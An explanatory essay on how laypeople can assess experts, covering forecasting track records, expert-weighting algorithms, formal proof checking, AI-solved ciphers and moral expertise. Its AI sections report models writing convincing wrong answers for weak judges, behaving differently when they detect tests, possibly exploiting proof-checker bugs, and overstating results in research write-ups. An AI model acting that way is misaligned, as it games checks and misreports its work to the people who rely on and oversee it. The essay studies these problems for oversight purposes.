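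An economist who warns that "difficulties may lie ahead" can claim success whatever happens, because the prediction is too vague to fail. Experts also tend to remind people of their successes and forget their failures. The best remedy for both problems is for experts to register precise predictions in advance, as forecasters do on the website Metaculus. Even then, someone has to decide beforehand how to score predictions about, say, a match that gets called off.

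### Two decades of political forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock took these precautions in the best-known study of expert forecasting. From the 1980s to 2003, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They predicted, for example, whether a country's government would stay in power or its economy would grow faster. Because they gave probabilities for well-defined outcomes, Tetlock could score every answer.

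Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that experts who forecast political events did, on average, little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules. They easily beat a group of undergraduates, but specialists were hardly better in their own areas than well-informed people from other fields. Experts who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. The experts whom journalists consulted most tended to be less accurate. When their predictions failed, many experts said they had almost been right or that the event was merely late.

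Tetlock's findings count against judging political experts by their credentials or fame. Nothing but track records would have revealed the problem so clearly, but compiling them took Tetlock about 20 years, and no voter can do that before an election.

Tetlock's later work suggests that forecasting skill is real. In a tournament that began in 2011, thousands of volunteers predicted world events, and his team named the most accurate 2% each year "superforecasters". About 70% of them stayed in the top group the following year. If the results had been pure luck, only about 2% would have done so. But most of these questions had answers within about a year, and in his earlier study accuracy fell towards chance for predictions several years ahead.

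### When experts follow the winners

Huang argues that track records can mislead even when they are public and scored correctly. In Huang's computer model, scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round, and some reason about the results more carelessly than others. The scientists also shift their opinions, to varying degrees, toward the average opinion of the colleagues who have predicted the tosses best so far. Some consult only the top 5%, and others as many as the top half.

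Huang compared this community with one whose members ranked each other but ignored each other's opinions. The scientists who listened to the best performers ended up less accurate, and the most respected among them were much less reliably the most accurate.

The trouble starts in the early rounds, when some scientists have good records by luck. Others copy them, and opinions soon become so similar that later results cannot separate the good scientists from the lucky ones. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who estimates 70% will barely outscore someone who estimates 72%, and telling them apart reliably would take thousands of tosses. The community became much more accurate when scientists waited 50 rounds before listening to anyone. Having half of them choose their advisers at random helped a little.

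The model is about scientists, and a novice who only watched the independent community could eventually have found its best members. The results are a stronger objection to Goldman's suggestion that novices ask proven experts to recommend others. If the experts have all followed the same early winners, their recommendations may reflect those winners' luck. Huang suggests that something similar may have happened in psychology, where striking early results influenced a lot of later research before others failed to replicate them, but admits that the parallel is imperfect.

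### Weighing experts by their mistakes

A novice with access to track records still has to decide how far to trust each expert. Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction*, recommends a family of methods from machine learning. One of them works like this:

1. Give each expert a weight of 1.
2. Before each event, ask every expert for a forecast and predict the weighted average.
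3. After the event, give each forecast a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (completely wrong). For a forecast of rain, the loss can be the distance between the stated probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0.
4. Multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a positive number that sets how quickly the novice loses faith in bad forecasters. Then return to step 2.

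Suppose Ann says there is a 90% chance of rain and Bob says 30%. The novice predicts 60%. It rains, so Ann's loss is 0.1 and Bob's is 0.7. If η is 1, their weights become 0.90 and 0.50, which gives Ann about 65% of the total. If Ann says 80% the next day and Bob says 20%, the novice predicts 59%.

With *N* experts and *T* rounds, the novice's total loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most:

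√(*T* ln *N* / 2)

The proof uses the sum of the experts' weights. This sum is never less than the best expert's weight, which stays fairly high if that expert does well. But whenever the novice's average does badly, the experts with most of the weight must have done badly too, so the sum shrinks. The novice therefore cannot lose much more than the best expert. The extra loss is at most (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8, and setting η to √(8 ln *N* / *T*) minimizes this bound and gives the formula above.

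| Rounds | Most the novice can lose beyond the better of 2 experts | Most the novice can lose beyond the best of 10 experts | Extra loss per round with 10 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 10.7 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 18.6 | 33.9 | 0.03 |

With ten experts, the guarantee is very good over 1,000 rounds but nearly useless over 20. If the best expert loses 300 points in 1,000 rounds, the novice loses at most about 334, while someone who always said 50% would lose 500. If the best expert loses 6 points in 20 rounds, the novice might lose almost 11, which is more than the 10 they would lose by ignoring the experts and saying 50% every time.

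These are worst cases, and novices will usually do better. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, in *How to Use Expert Advice*, make no assumption about how the outcomes arise, so their guarantees hold even if an enemy of the novice chooses them. The method does need several other things:

- The novice must see every forecast before the event and learn the outcome afterwards. There are versions for novices who miss some outcomes, but their guarantees are weaker.
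- The loss on any round must have a fixed maximum, and an average of several forecasts must never cost more than the average of their losses.
- The novice must be able to act on an average. A patient cannot have 60% of an operation, so Herrmann suggests using the method to form probabilities and making the decision separately.
- At least one of the experts must be good. With ten frauds, the novice will do about as well as the best fraud.
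- The value of η above requires the novice to know the number of rounds in advance, though a novice who doesn't can adjust it along the way at some cost.

Forecasts are also harder to score when the decision they inform changes the outcome. A city's spending on heatstroke doesn't affect the chance of a hurricane, so the city can score hurricane forecasters normally. But if a government asks what will happen to house prices under two policies and adopts one, it will never find out which experts were right about the other policy.

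Checking a track record works best in fields like weather forecasting, where predictions are frequent and the results arrive quickly. A juror who hears two witnesses in a single trial can hardly use this method.

### Checking a proof that nobody could read

Novices can check experts' answers to some questions without waiting for events. Herrmann imagines a novice watching two mathematicians answer a problem that she cannot solve. If a reliable computer can check their answers, the answers become exoteric for her, meaning that she can tell whether they are right.

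In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and it runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

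The code was 17 million lines long, too much for anyone to read overnight. By the next day, however, dozens of people had compiled it, several checking programs had accepted the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had certified it as correct. The people who ran these checks did not need to be able to find the proof or even follow it, but they did have to trust the checker and the wording of the theorem.

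The wording matters because a computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that if *n* is at least 3, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. A careless programmer might write "natural numbers" instead, which would make the statement false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

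The Riemann hypothesis was a relatively easy case. Experts had already carefully examined its statement in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Other theorems are harder to state. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

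The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted the proof, but it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. It also got past a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of a different bug.

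Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers, and knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main checker had missed. De Moura, who created Lean, soon reported that an AI search had found several more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, had caught them all. Independent checkers are therefore worth having, though novices should make sure the checkers are up to date.

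Lean now also comes with con-leche, a checker whose rules have been mathematically proved consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that users still have to trust the set theory behind that proof and the software that turns con-leche into a working program. A second version, written in another programming language, makes an undetected software bug much less likely.

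Claude found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and also wrote con-leche, under close human supervision, so a novice who has learned to worry about shared mistakes might be suspicious. But Lean's official kernel and nanoda accepted the proof too, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, published the scripts for these checks so that anyone with a powerful enough computer could repeat them.

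A layperson who cannot read Lean still depends on other people's word that the theorem is correctly stated and that the checks took place. This is far less to take on trust than 17 million lines of mathematics, and thousands of people can expose a mistake. Unusually, mathematicians knew that the theorem was true before they could fully explain why. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's draft guide to the proof was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 unproved hypotheses.

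### Reading Napoleon's letters

Solutions to ciphers are easier for laypeople to check. In September 2026, the engineer Carter Church gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an image of a coded letter that Napoleon had ordered in 1809, and it produced a solution six hours later. Church told Live Science (*AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*) that a wrong key had "essentially zero chance" of producing coherent text that fitted the history. A reader who knows French can apply the key and see whether it produces sentences.

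Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking for this, and asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the result. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), Tomokiyo said in October that people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on the list since mid-September. This is an unusually good track record because Tomokiyo had chosen the problems before the models attempted them, which limits selective reporting, and because the problems were hard enough that human codebreakers had failed to solve them.

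Shorter ciphers provide a weaker test. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes a solution to a 370-year-old puzzle of only 64 numbers. A wrong key has far fewer chances to produce nonsense in 64 numbers than in two dozen lines of text, especially if the solver can adjust the rule along the way. When *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) reported the solution, a reader soon posted a link to a claimed refutation. Laypeople should be less confident in this solution than in Church's.

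### From checked answers to unchecked ones

Someone who has seen an AI system prove theorems and break ciphers still has reason to be careful about trusting its other answers, as OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Three of the others contained a sign error and have since been retracted, according to the Xena post. Three out of roughly 400 is a low rate, but it includes only the mistakes found so far.

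Even the papers with Lean code contain claims that nobody has checked by computer. For about 38 of 290 such results, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

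Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a written proof into the proof checker Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. The theorem is then proved, but the written argument may still be wrong, so a novice can trust the formal theorem without trusting the written argument. They find such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

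If checking is possible but takes a lot of work, a novice can check a random sample. Suppose a system has answered 10,000 questions and specialists find no mistakes in 100 answers chosen at random. If 3% of all the answers were wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes in the sample would be less than 5%, so the novice can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 3%. Checking the 100 easiest answers would not justify this conclusion, because the system may do worse on the rest.

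No sample can include answers that nobody can check, so to trust those, the novice has to assume that the system is about as good at them as at the answers that can be checked. One reason to doubt this with AI is that developers can reward a model for correct proofs, because a computer can recognise them, but on many other questions they can only reward answers that convince a judge. In the 2026 experiments on debate training by Kenton and colleagues, when a weaker judge rewarded a model without hearing a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that looked right. A system could therefore be superb at mathematics but merely convincing about economic policy. Human experts' abilities also vary between tasks, and in some fields nobody ever learns the outcome.

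### From competence to honesty

An adviser who knows the right answer may not give it. Suppose two advisers know everything, but one always tells the truth and the other does so only when someone is going to check. After 100 checked answers, both have perfect records. Each was certain to produce this record, so it doesn't help a novice tell which adviser they are dealing with.

Surprise checks can help, provided the adviser cannot tell which answers people will check. This is hard to ensure with AI, because models sometimes detect tests and behave differently during them. It is harder still with questions that nobody can check, since a capable adviser may be able to identify them.

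A formal proof largely avoids the problem, because a sound checker rejects an invalid step whatever the author's motives. The main danger is that an AI agent might look for a bug in the checker instead of a proof. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had not seen an agent try this unprompted but still thought that verified checkers were needed (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

Most advice has no such protection. A swindler may promptly repay several small loans to get a large one, and a lender who checks his record will find nothing wrong. Reweighting experts by their past losses would not protect the lender either, because the method's guarantee depends on a fixed maximum loss per round, and a single large loan can cost the lender far more than all the small ones combined.

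## What if outcomes never show who was right?

In some fields, nobody can compile the track records that Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence, because nothing that happens later shows whose advice was right. Unlike a lender who trusts a swindler and then loses the money, a family that takes bad advice about ending a parent's life support may never find out that the advice was bad.

The lack of outcomes may also make the experts worse, because people mostly learn a skill by trying things and seeing what happens. An adviser who never sees the results of their advice may become more confident over 30 years without becoming much more skilled.

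### When experience produces skill

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition. Some study the mistakes that professionals make, while others study firefighters and nurses who make excellent decisions in seconds. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), came from opposite camps and worked out together when each is right. They concluded that an intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

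1. The environment is regular enough that signs the expert can perceive are reliably linked to what happens next.
2. The expert has had a good chance to learn these regularities, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Chess meets both conditions, since the whole position is visible and opponents soon punish bad moves. Picking individual shares fails the first, because the signs available to a stockbroker hardly predict the price. Reading X-rays meets the first, since tumours leave regular traces, but it can fail the second, because a radiologist who misses a tumour may never hear about it.

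People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself, because he felt their tongues without washing his hands in between.

A novice can often check these conditions without knowing the field, by asking how soon an adviser learns of a mistake. The answer will usually be the same for two rivals, so it helps the novice decide how far to trust them but not which one to prefer. Sometimes the answers differ. A surgeon who follows up every patient for five years has had a better chance to learn than one who never sees them again.

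Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had reached a similar view by comparing professions. The experts who did well included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and accountants. Those who did badly included clinical psychologists, parole officers, court judges, personnel selectors and stockbrokers. Nurses, doctors and auditors did well at some of their tasks and badly at others. Experts tended to do well when they judged things rather than people's behaviour, and when the task was repetitive and gave them feedback.

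The lists are more than 30 years old, and some of their entries are hard to check. They include court judges among the experts who do badly, for example, though no outcome shows what the right sentence was. Researchers can give several judges the same case and compare their sentences. If the sentences vary widely, some of the judges must be wrong, but similar sentences would not show that any of them was right. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler argue that expertise should mean superior performance that an expert can repeat, and they warn against judging it by style of reasoning instead. Their advice is good where there is some performance to measure.

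### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a "cognitive island" if only experts can evaluate other experts in it. Novices have no test of expertise in such a field, and it has no link to another field where they do. Particle physics is probably not an island, because a novice who cannot follow the theory can still see that machines built with its help work. Nguyen considers morality and art the most likely islands. Plato's claim that only a doctor can recognise a doctor is false, because novices can see whether patients recover or die, but a similar claim about experts on an island would be true.

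Some philosophers conclude that when outcomes never show who was right, people who need good advice have no way of finding it. Nguyen thinks this is too pessimistic, but he warns of a "runaway echo chamber", in which people with poor judgment choose poor advisers, who then make their judgment worse.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose people choose between two moral advisers by comparing the advisers' answers with their own on a long list of yes-or-no questions. One adviser is right 90% of the time and the other 20%, and everyone's mistakes are independent. People follow the adviser who agrees with them more often, which moves their own accuracy halfway towards that adviser's.

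| Person's accuracy | Agreement with the good adviser | Agreement with the bad adviser | Accuracy after following the preferred adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 44% | 75% |
| 75% | 70% | 35% | 83% |
| 40% | 42% | 56% | 30% |
| 30% | 34% | 62% | 25% |

Two people who start at 60% and 40% are at 83% and 25% after two rounds, and each is more confident than before of having chosen well. In this model, people prefer the better adviser if they are right more than half the time and the worse one if they are right less than half the time. People can easily be wrong more than half the time on questions their society gets systematically wrong. Someone who grew up among slaveholders, for example, might well have found slavery's defenders wise and the abolitionists unhinged.

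Good judgment gives a person little protection against an adviser who shares their mistakes. Someone who is right 60% of the time agrees with the good adviser on 58% of questions, but would agree on all of them with an adviser who held the same opinions. A person who judged advisers by agreement would therefore rate a sycophantic chatbot well above the good adviser.

Nguyen's moderate view is that people on an island still have some resources. Hardly anyone is a complete novice about right and wrong, so people can test an adviser on easy cases and drop one who approves of torturing animals for fun, though two serious contenders will both pass. An adviser can also help people see something for themselves, as when a critic points out a pattern in a piece of music and the listener then hears it. And people who know about the echo chamber can deliberately spend time with thoughtful advisers they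 disagree with. None of this guarantees escape from the echo chamber, since people also use their own judgment to decide which cases are easy and who is thoughtful.

### Finding a moral expert

Hospitals employ ethics consultants, so who counts as a moral expert has some practical importance. The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that even if moral experts exist, there is a "credentials problem" in identifying them. Moral experts don't need anyone else's expertise, and the people who do need it don't know enough to tell whether advice about a complicated situation is correct. They therefore can't tell whether the adviser is an expert.

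Cholbi also thinks the usual account of moral expertise requires too little. On that account, a moral expert is someone who reliably gives correct advice and can justify it well, even if they are completely unmoved by it themselves. If experts must also be moved by their own advice, novices can check whether advisers live as they tell others to live. But this check only exposes hypocrites, since a sincere fanatic would pass it.

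In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Cholbi (2018) adds that moral expertise consists partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If so, moral experts are harder to identify, because philosophers have not agreed on which theory that is.

The best reply to the credentials problem is that people can often judge a moral argument without first deciding whether to trust the person who makes it. In 1972, Peter Singer argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a child from drowning in a pond should also give money to save children far away. Readers can consider whether distance matters without knowing Singer's credentials. They can't judge an esoteric premise about a drug, but once someone has raised the question of distance, they can think about it as well as most philosophers can. The philosopher's skill is in finding the case and working out what follows from it.

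This reply works better for some questions than others. A family at a patient's bedside may have an hour to decide, and there may be no argument that settles how much weight to give conflicting considerations. The consultant can then offer only a judgment, and the family must again decide whose judgment to trust.

A novice can test that judgment without knowing the right answers by checking, as with a chatbot, whether an irrelevant detail changes an expert's verdict. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. This is evidence against trusting philosophers' snap judgments, but weaker evidence against arguments they have spent years on.

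### Borrowing credibility

Under Nguyen's definition, a field is no longer an island if a novice can link it to a field that has a test. Nobody can observe how a seabed formed 300 million years ago, but geologists use some of the same methods to reconstruct ancient seabeds and to predict where a company will find oil. Drilling shows whether those predictions are right, so a novice has reason to trust geologists about the distant past.

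The link is much weaker when two fields share only a general skill, such as careful reasoning. An excellent statistician may also reason well about justice, but Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals with real skill at some tasks often make confident judgments in tasks where they have no skill. Shanteau's doctors and auditors did well at some tasks and badly at others, despite bringing the same training and the same minds to both.

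How much an expert's success in a field where answers can be checked should count in one where they can't depends on how strongly success in the two fields is correlated. Nobody can measure that correlation directly, because the answers in the second field can't be scored. The closest substitute is to measure the correlation between similar fields that both have outcomes, and check whether it weakens as the fields become less alike. If people who forecast well over one year also forecast well over five, that is some reason to listen to their 20-year forecasts.

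Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes a similar strategy for automating alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. It recommends using AI systems first for experimental work, including work on better ways to evaluate research. Developers could then try those evaluation methods on questions with known answers before relying on them elsewhere. The strategy is sensible, but it assumes that a method that works on checkable questions will also work on the others.

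### AI research with a score

AI research contains both kinds of question, so it shows how differently AI systems can perform on them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, in small language models. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score on several benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw, and on larger models.

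Chen and colleagues compared the agents' methods with 30 ideas from 28 people who had published on these faults. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the humans 20%.

The humans had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents had almost ideal conditions by Kahneman and Klein's standard, with fast, clear feedback on a stable task. The same feedback helps a human supervisor, who can see that a method raised the scores even if they couldn't have invented it. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) found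 a similar strength on eight research tasks with measurable results. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments well enough to match the best human expert's score with less than half the computation.

The scores are still only a stand-in for how a model will behave in use, which is what people care about. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark instead of several, their improvements did not carry over to other tests.

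### AI research without a score

Decisions about which research to do are harder to grade. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to rate proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among researchers who had discussed the proposals with a partner and felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with people from a different discussion, so the rise wasn't just due to partners giving way to each other.

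They then kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other, out of five. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

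TASTE measures how often AI systems agree with researchers about which of two research proposals is better. It doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody carried out the 92 pairs of proposals to see which was better, so its results don't show that AI systems are bad at judging research. If the researchers' mistakes were independent, their 77% agreement with each other would mean that each picked the better proposal about 87% of the time, and the best model would be right about 64% of the time. But all ten researchers came from two organisations, and if they agreed because they followed the same fashion, their agreement would be no evidence of quality.

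Chen and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt researchers' judgment too. On three of the seven faults, no human idea improved every safety benchmark while leaving the model's other abilities intact. Those were different researchers doing a different task, but they presumably expected their ideas to work.

Transcripts of the TASTE discussions help show which disagreements an outcome could settle. About 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix. Another 23% were about predictions, such as how well a technique would generalise, which an experiment could in principle settle. But 21% arose because people weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, and those disagreements may have no right answer.

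The models also failed a consistency test, which a novice could run without knowing the right answer. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) similarly reports that small changes to the set-up produced very different verdicts. This inconsistency is better evidence against the models' judgment than their disagreement with ten researchers.

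One way to score research judgment is to compare it with what researchers go on to do. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had models write proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. What a field publishes is an outcome of a sort, but this test rewards predicting the field's next move, even though that move may be a mistake.

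### When the write-up is all there is

A novice who cannot judge a piece of research may have to rely on the researcher's own account of it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, suggests that this is risky when the researcher is a current AI model. Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated what they had done. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

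Epoch AI could detect the exaggeration because it could measure the gain. If the models had been writing about whether some future system would deceive its developers, there would have been nothing to measure, and a reader might have mistaken the same confident tone for knowledge. Reading the record of the work as well as the write-up may not be enough. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes researchers who read the agents' long, jargon-filled logs and often formed a wrong impression.

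In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that such errors could convince developers that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI agent is trying to mislead anyone. Studies by similar agents may all share a mistake, as studies by human researchers can. In a field where predictions can be checked against outcomes, a failed prediction would eventually expose the mistake, but a safety assessment has to be right before the system is in use.

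## Where does an expert's authority end?

A novice who has found a competent and honest expert still needs to know which questions that expert can answer. Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and the Nobel Peace Prize, then announced that huge doses of vitamin C could cure colds and treat cancer. Medical researchers found no such benefits in their studies. Pauling, whose campaign was funded by manufacturers of vitamin C tablets, accused the researchers of fraud and careless science.

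*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) uses Pauling to introduce epistemic trespassing, in which experts in one field judge questions in another field where they lack competence. Its other examples include the biologist Richard Dawkins on religion and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who called philosophy useless. Philosophers trespass too. Reviewers complained that Colin McGinn had written a book about disgust without knowing the research on it. McGinn replied that his question was philosophical, so he could ignore that research.

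*Pseudoexpertise* distinguishes trespassers from pseudoexperts, who claim expertise they don't have. Tyson never claimed to be an expert on philosophy. Checking credentials may expose a pseudoexpert, but Pauling's prizes were real, and a novice who looked them up would probably have trusted him more.

### Missing evidence and missing skills

For Ballantyne, expertise in a field requires enough evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser may lack either or both. Suppose a physicist predicts the course of an epidemic:

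- The physicist may be able to handle the equations but not know that clinics report fewer cases at weekends.
- The physicist may have read the epidemiologists' papers but be unable to tell which studies were badly designed.
- The physicist may lack both the data and the skill to interpret them.

Ballantyne argues that experts who recognise that they are in one of these positions should become less confident, unless they have good reason to think that the gap doesn't matter. He considers three possible reasons:

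1. The other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne admits that astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks, but thinks he can safely ignore them.
2. The expert's own evidence settles the question. In that case, it is puzzling that other people are still arguing about it.
3. The expert's skills carry over to the new field.

*On epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that dismissing astrology this way convinces only people who already think it worthless. Someone could dismiss religion or critical theory on the same grounds. Ballantyne partly anticipates this when he says that calling a field worthless is far easier than reliably recognising that it is.

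He expects most trespassers to claim that their skills carry over, and psychologists have studied when skills do. In a 1941 repeat of a 1908 experiment, boys shot at a target under water. When the experimenters changed the depth, boys who had first learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit the target than those who hadn't. In a 1991 study, historians and high-school students tried to explain a battle using conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did better than other historians, but historians as a group did better than the students. However, children in Brazil who could do sums while selling peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school.

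Research suggests that skills carry over best between similar tasks, so Ballantyne thinks experts need a track record in another field before they claim competence there. For example, a classical pianist who claims to play jazz should demonstrate it. Much of this research involved schoolchildren, so it is weak evidence about scientists, but asking for a track record is still sensible.

Experts who trespass on another field often don't notice that they lack the knowledge it requires. Ballantyne attributes this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject also lack the knowledge they would need to recognise their mistakes. Psychologists disagree about how much of this effect is a statistical artefact. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* gives another explanation, that people generally think they understand how things work much better than they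 do. It concludes that experts in other subjects are poorly placed to settle disputes between epidemiologists.

### Should experts say when they are outsiders?

In *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021), the philosopher Joshua DiPaolo finds several limitations in Ballantyne's analysis. He thinks an account of what is wrong with trespassing should cover people who don't acknowledge that they are doing it. Ballantyne's argument is mainly about experts who recognise the gap in their knowledge, which Pauling apparently never did.

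DiPaolo also thinks the explanation should involve the trespasser's expertise. A taxi driver with firm views on vitamin C may lack the same medical knowledge that Pauling lacked, so ignorance alone does not explain what made Pauling's case special. One difference is that more people will believe a Nobel laureate. Pauling's fame gave novices what looked like a good reason to trust him (R*), although he had earned that fame in a different field.

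The philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposes that experts speaking outside their field should say that they are not speaking as experts whenever listeners might reasonably think they are. Outsiders could still contribute ideas, and novices would know to give those ideas less weight. But the rule helps only if experts notice that they have left their field. Listeners may also ignore the warning, just as people in the experiments on conflicts of interest often gave biased advice too much weight even after the adviser disclosed the bias.

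*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that expert witnesses must not trespass, even with a disclaimer, and that judges should exclude those who recognisably do. The paper also claims that judges, lawyers and jurors can often recognise trespassers from their credentials and track records. This should work for a geologist who testifies about vaccines, but it works less well when a question belongs to several fields. At the Read trial, for example, both crash specialists and doctors might have relevant expertise on the cause of O'Keefe's injuries.

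### Outsiders who were right

Outsiders sometimes solve problems that specialists could not. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two chemists argued that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. Many palaeontologists objected, but most scientists now accept that an asteroid impact was at least a major cause of the extinction. A layperson in 1980 who thought a physicist had no authority to contradict palaeontologists would have dismissed a very good idea.

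Alvarez had advantages that Pauling lacked, since he worked with a geologist and his evidence came from chemical measurements his team knew how to make. People also remember the outsiders who were right and forget most of the others, so a few famous successes don't show that outsiders are usually worth believing.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they think that to justify trespassing, outsiders must also know whom to defer to and how far, and take the field's existing opinions and debates very seriously. This seems a good standard, and a novice can check parts of it. An outsider who has never mentioned the specialists' main objection probably doesn't meet it. If the outsider does discuss the objection, a novice may be unable to tell whether the discussion is any good.

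Ballantyne objects to experts holding confident opinions about other fields, but not to their investigating them. A similar distinction is useful for novices. Specialists can test an outsider's idea, so they may have good reason to consider it long before a layperson has good reason to believe it.

### Whose question is it?

Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" if answering it well takes evidence or skills from more than one field. One of his examples is the extinction of the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Such questions make trespassing common, since few people are experts in every field involved.

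A question can be hybridized, meaning that it takes expertise from more than one field to answer, before anyone notices. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers mostly studied free will by analysing concepts and inventing thought experiments. Neuroscientists and psychologists later produced evidence that they thought was also relevant. A layperson who consulted a leading philosopher in 1970 could hardly have known that relevant evidence might come from another field. Philosophers could limit themselves to the narrower question of whether free will is compatible with determinism, but Ballantyne points out that this question raises others about the laws of nature and people's intuitions, which other specialists study.

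Experts also disagree about who the outsiders are. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long* complains that kidney specialists chaired the Canadian panel on breast screening guidelines in both 2011 and 2018, and that the team included no breast surgeon, radiologist or oncologist. The panel's defenders could reply that its main task was to assess clinical trials, which takes statistical skill, and that radiologists have a financial interest in screening. Radiologists could answer that people who don't read scans may not notice when a trial used poor ones. To decide who the outsiders are, a novice would need to know which kind of evidence matters most, which is part of what the experts disagree about.

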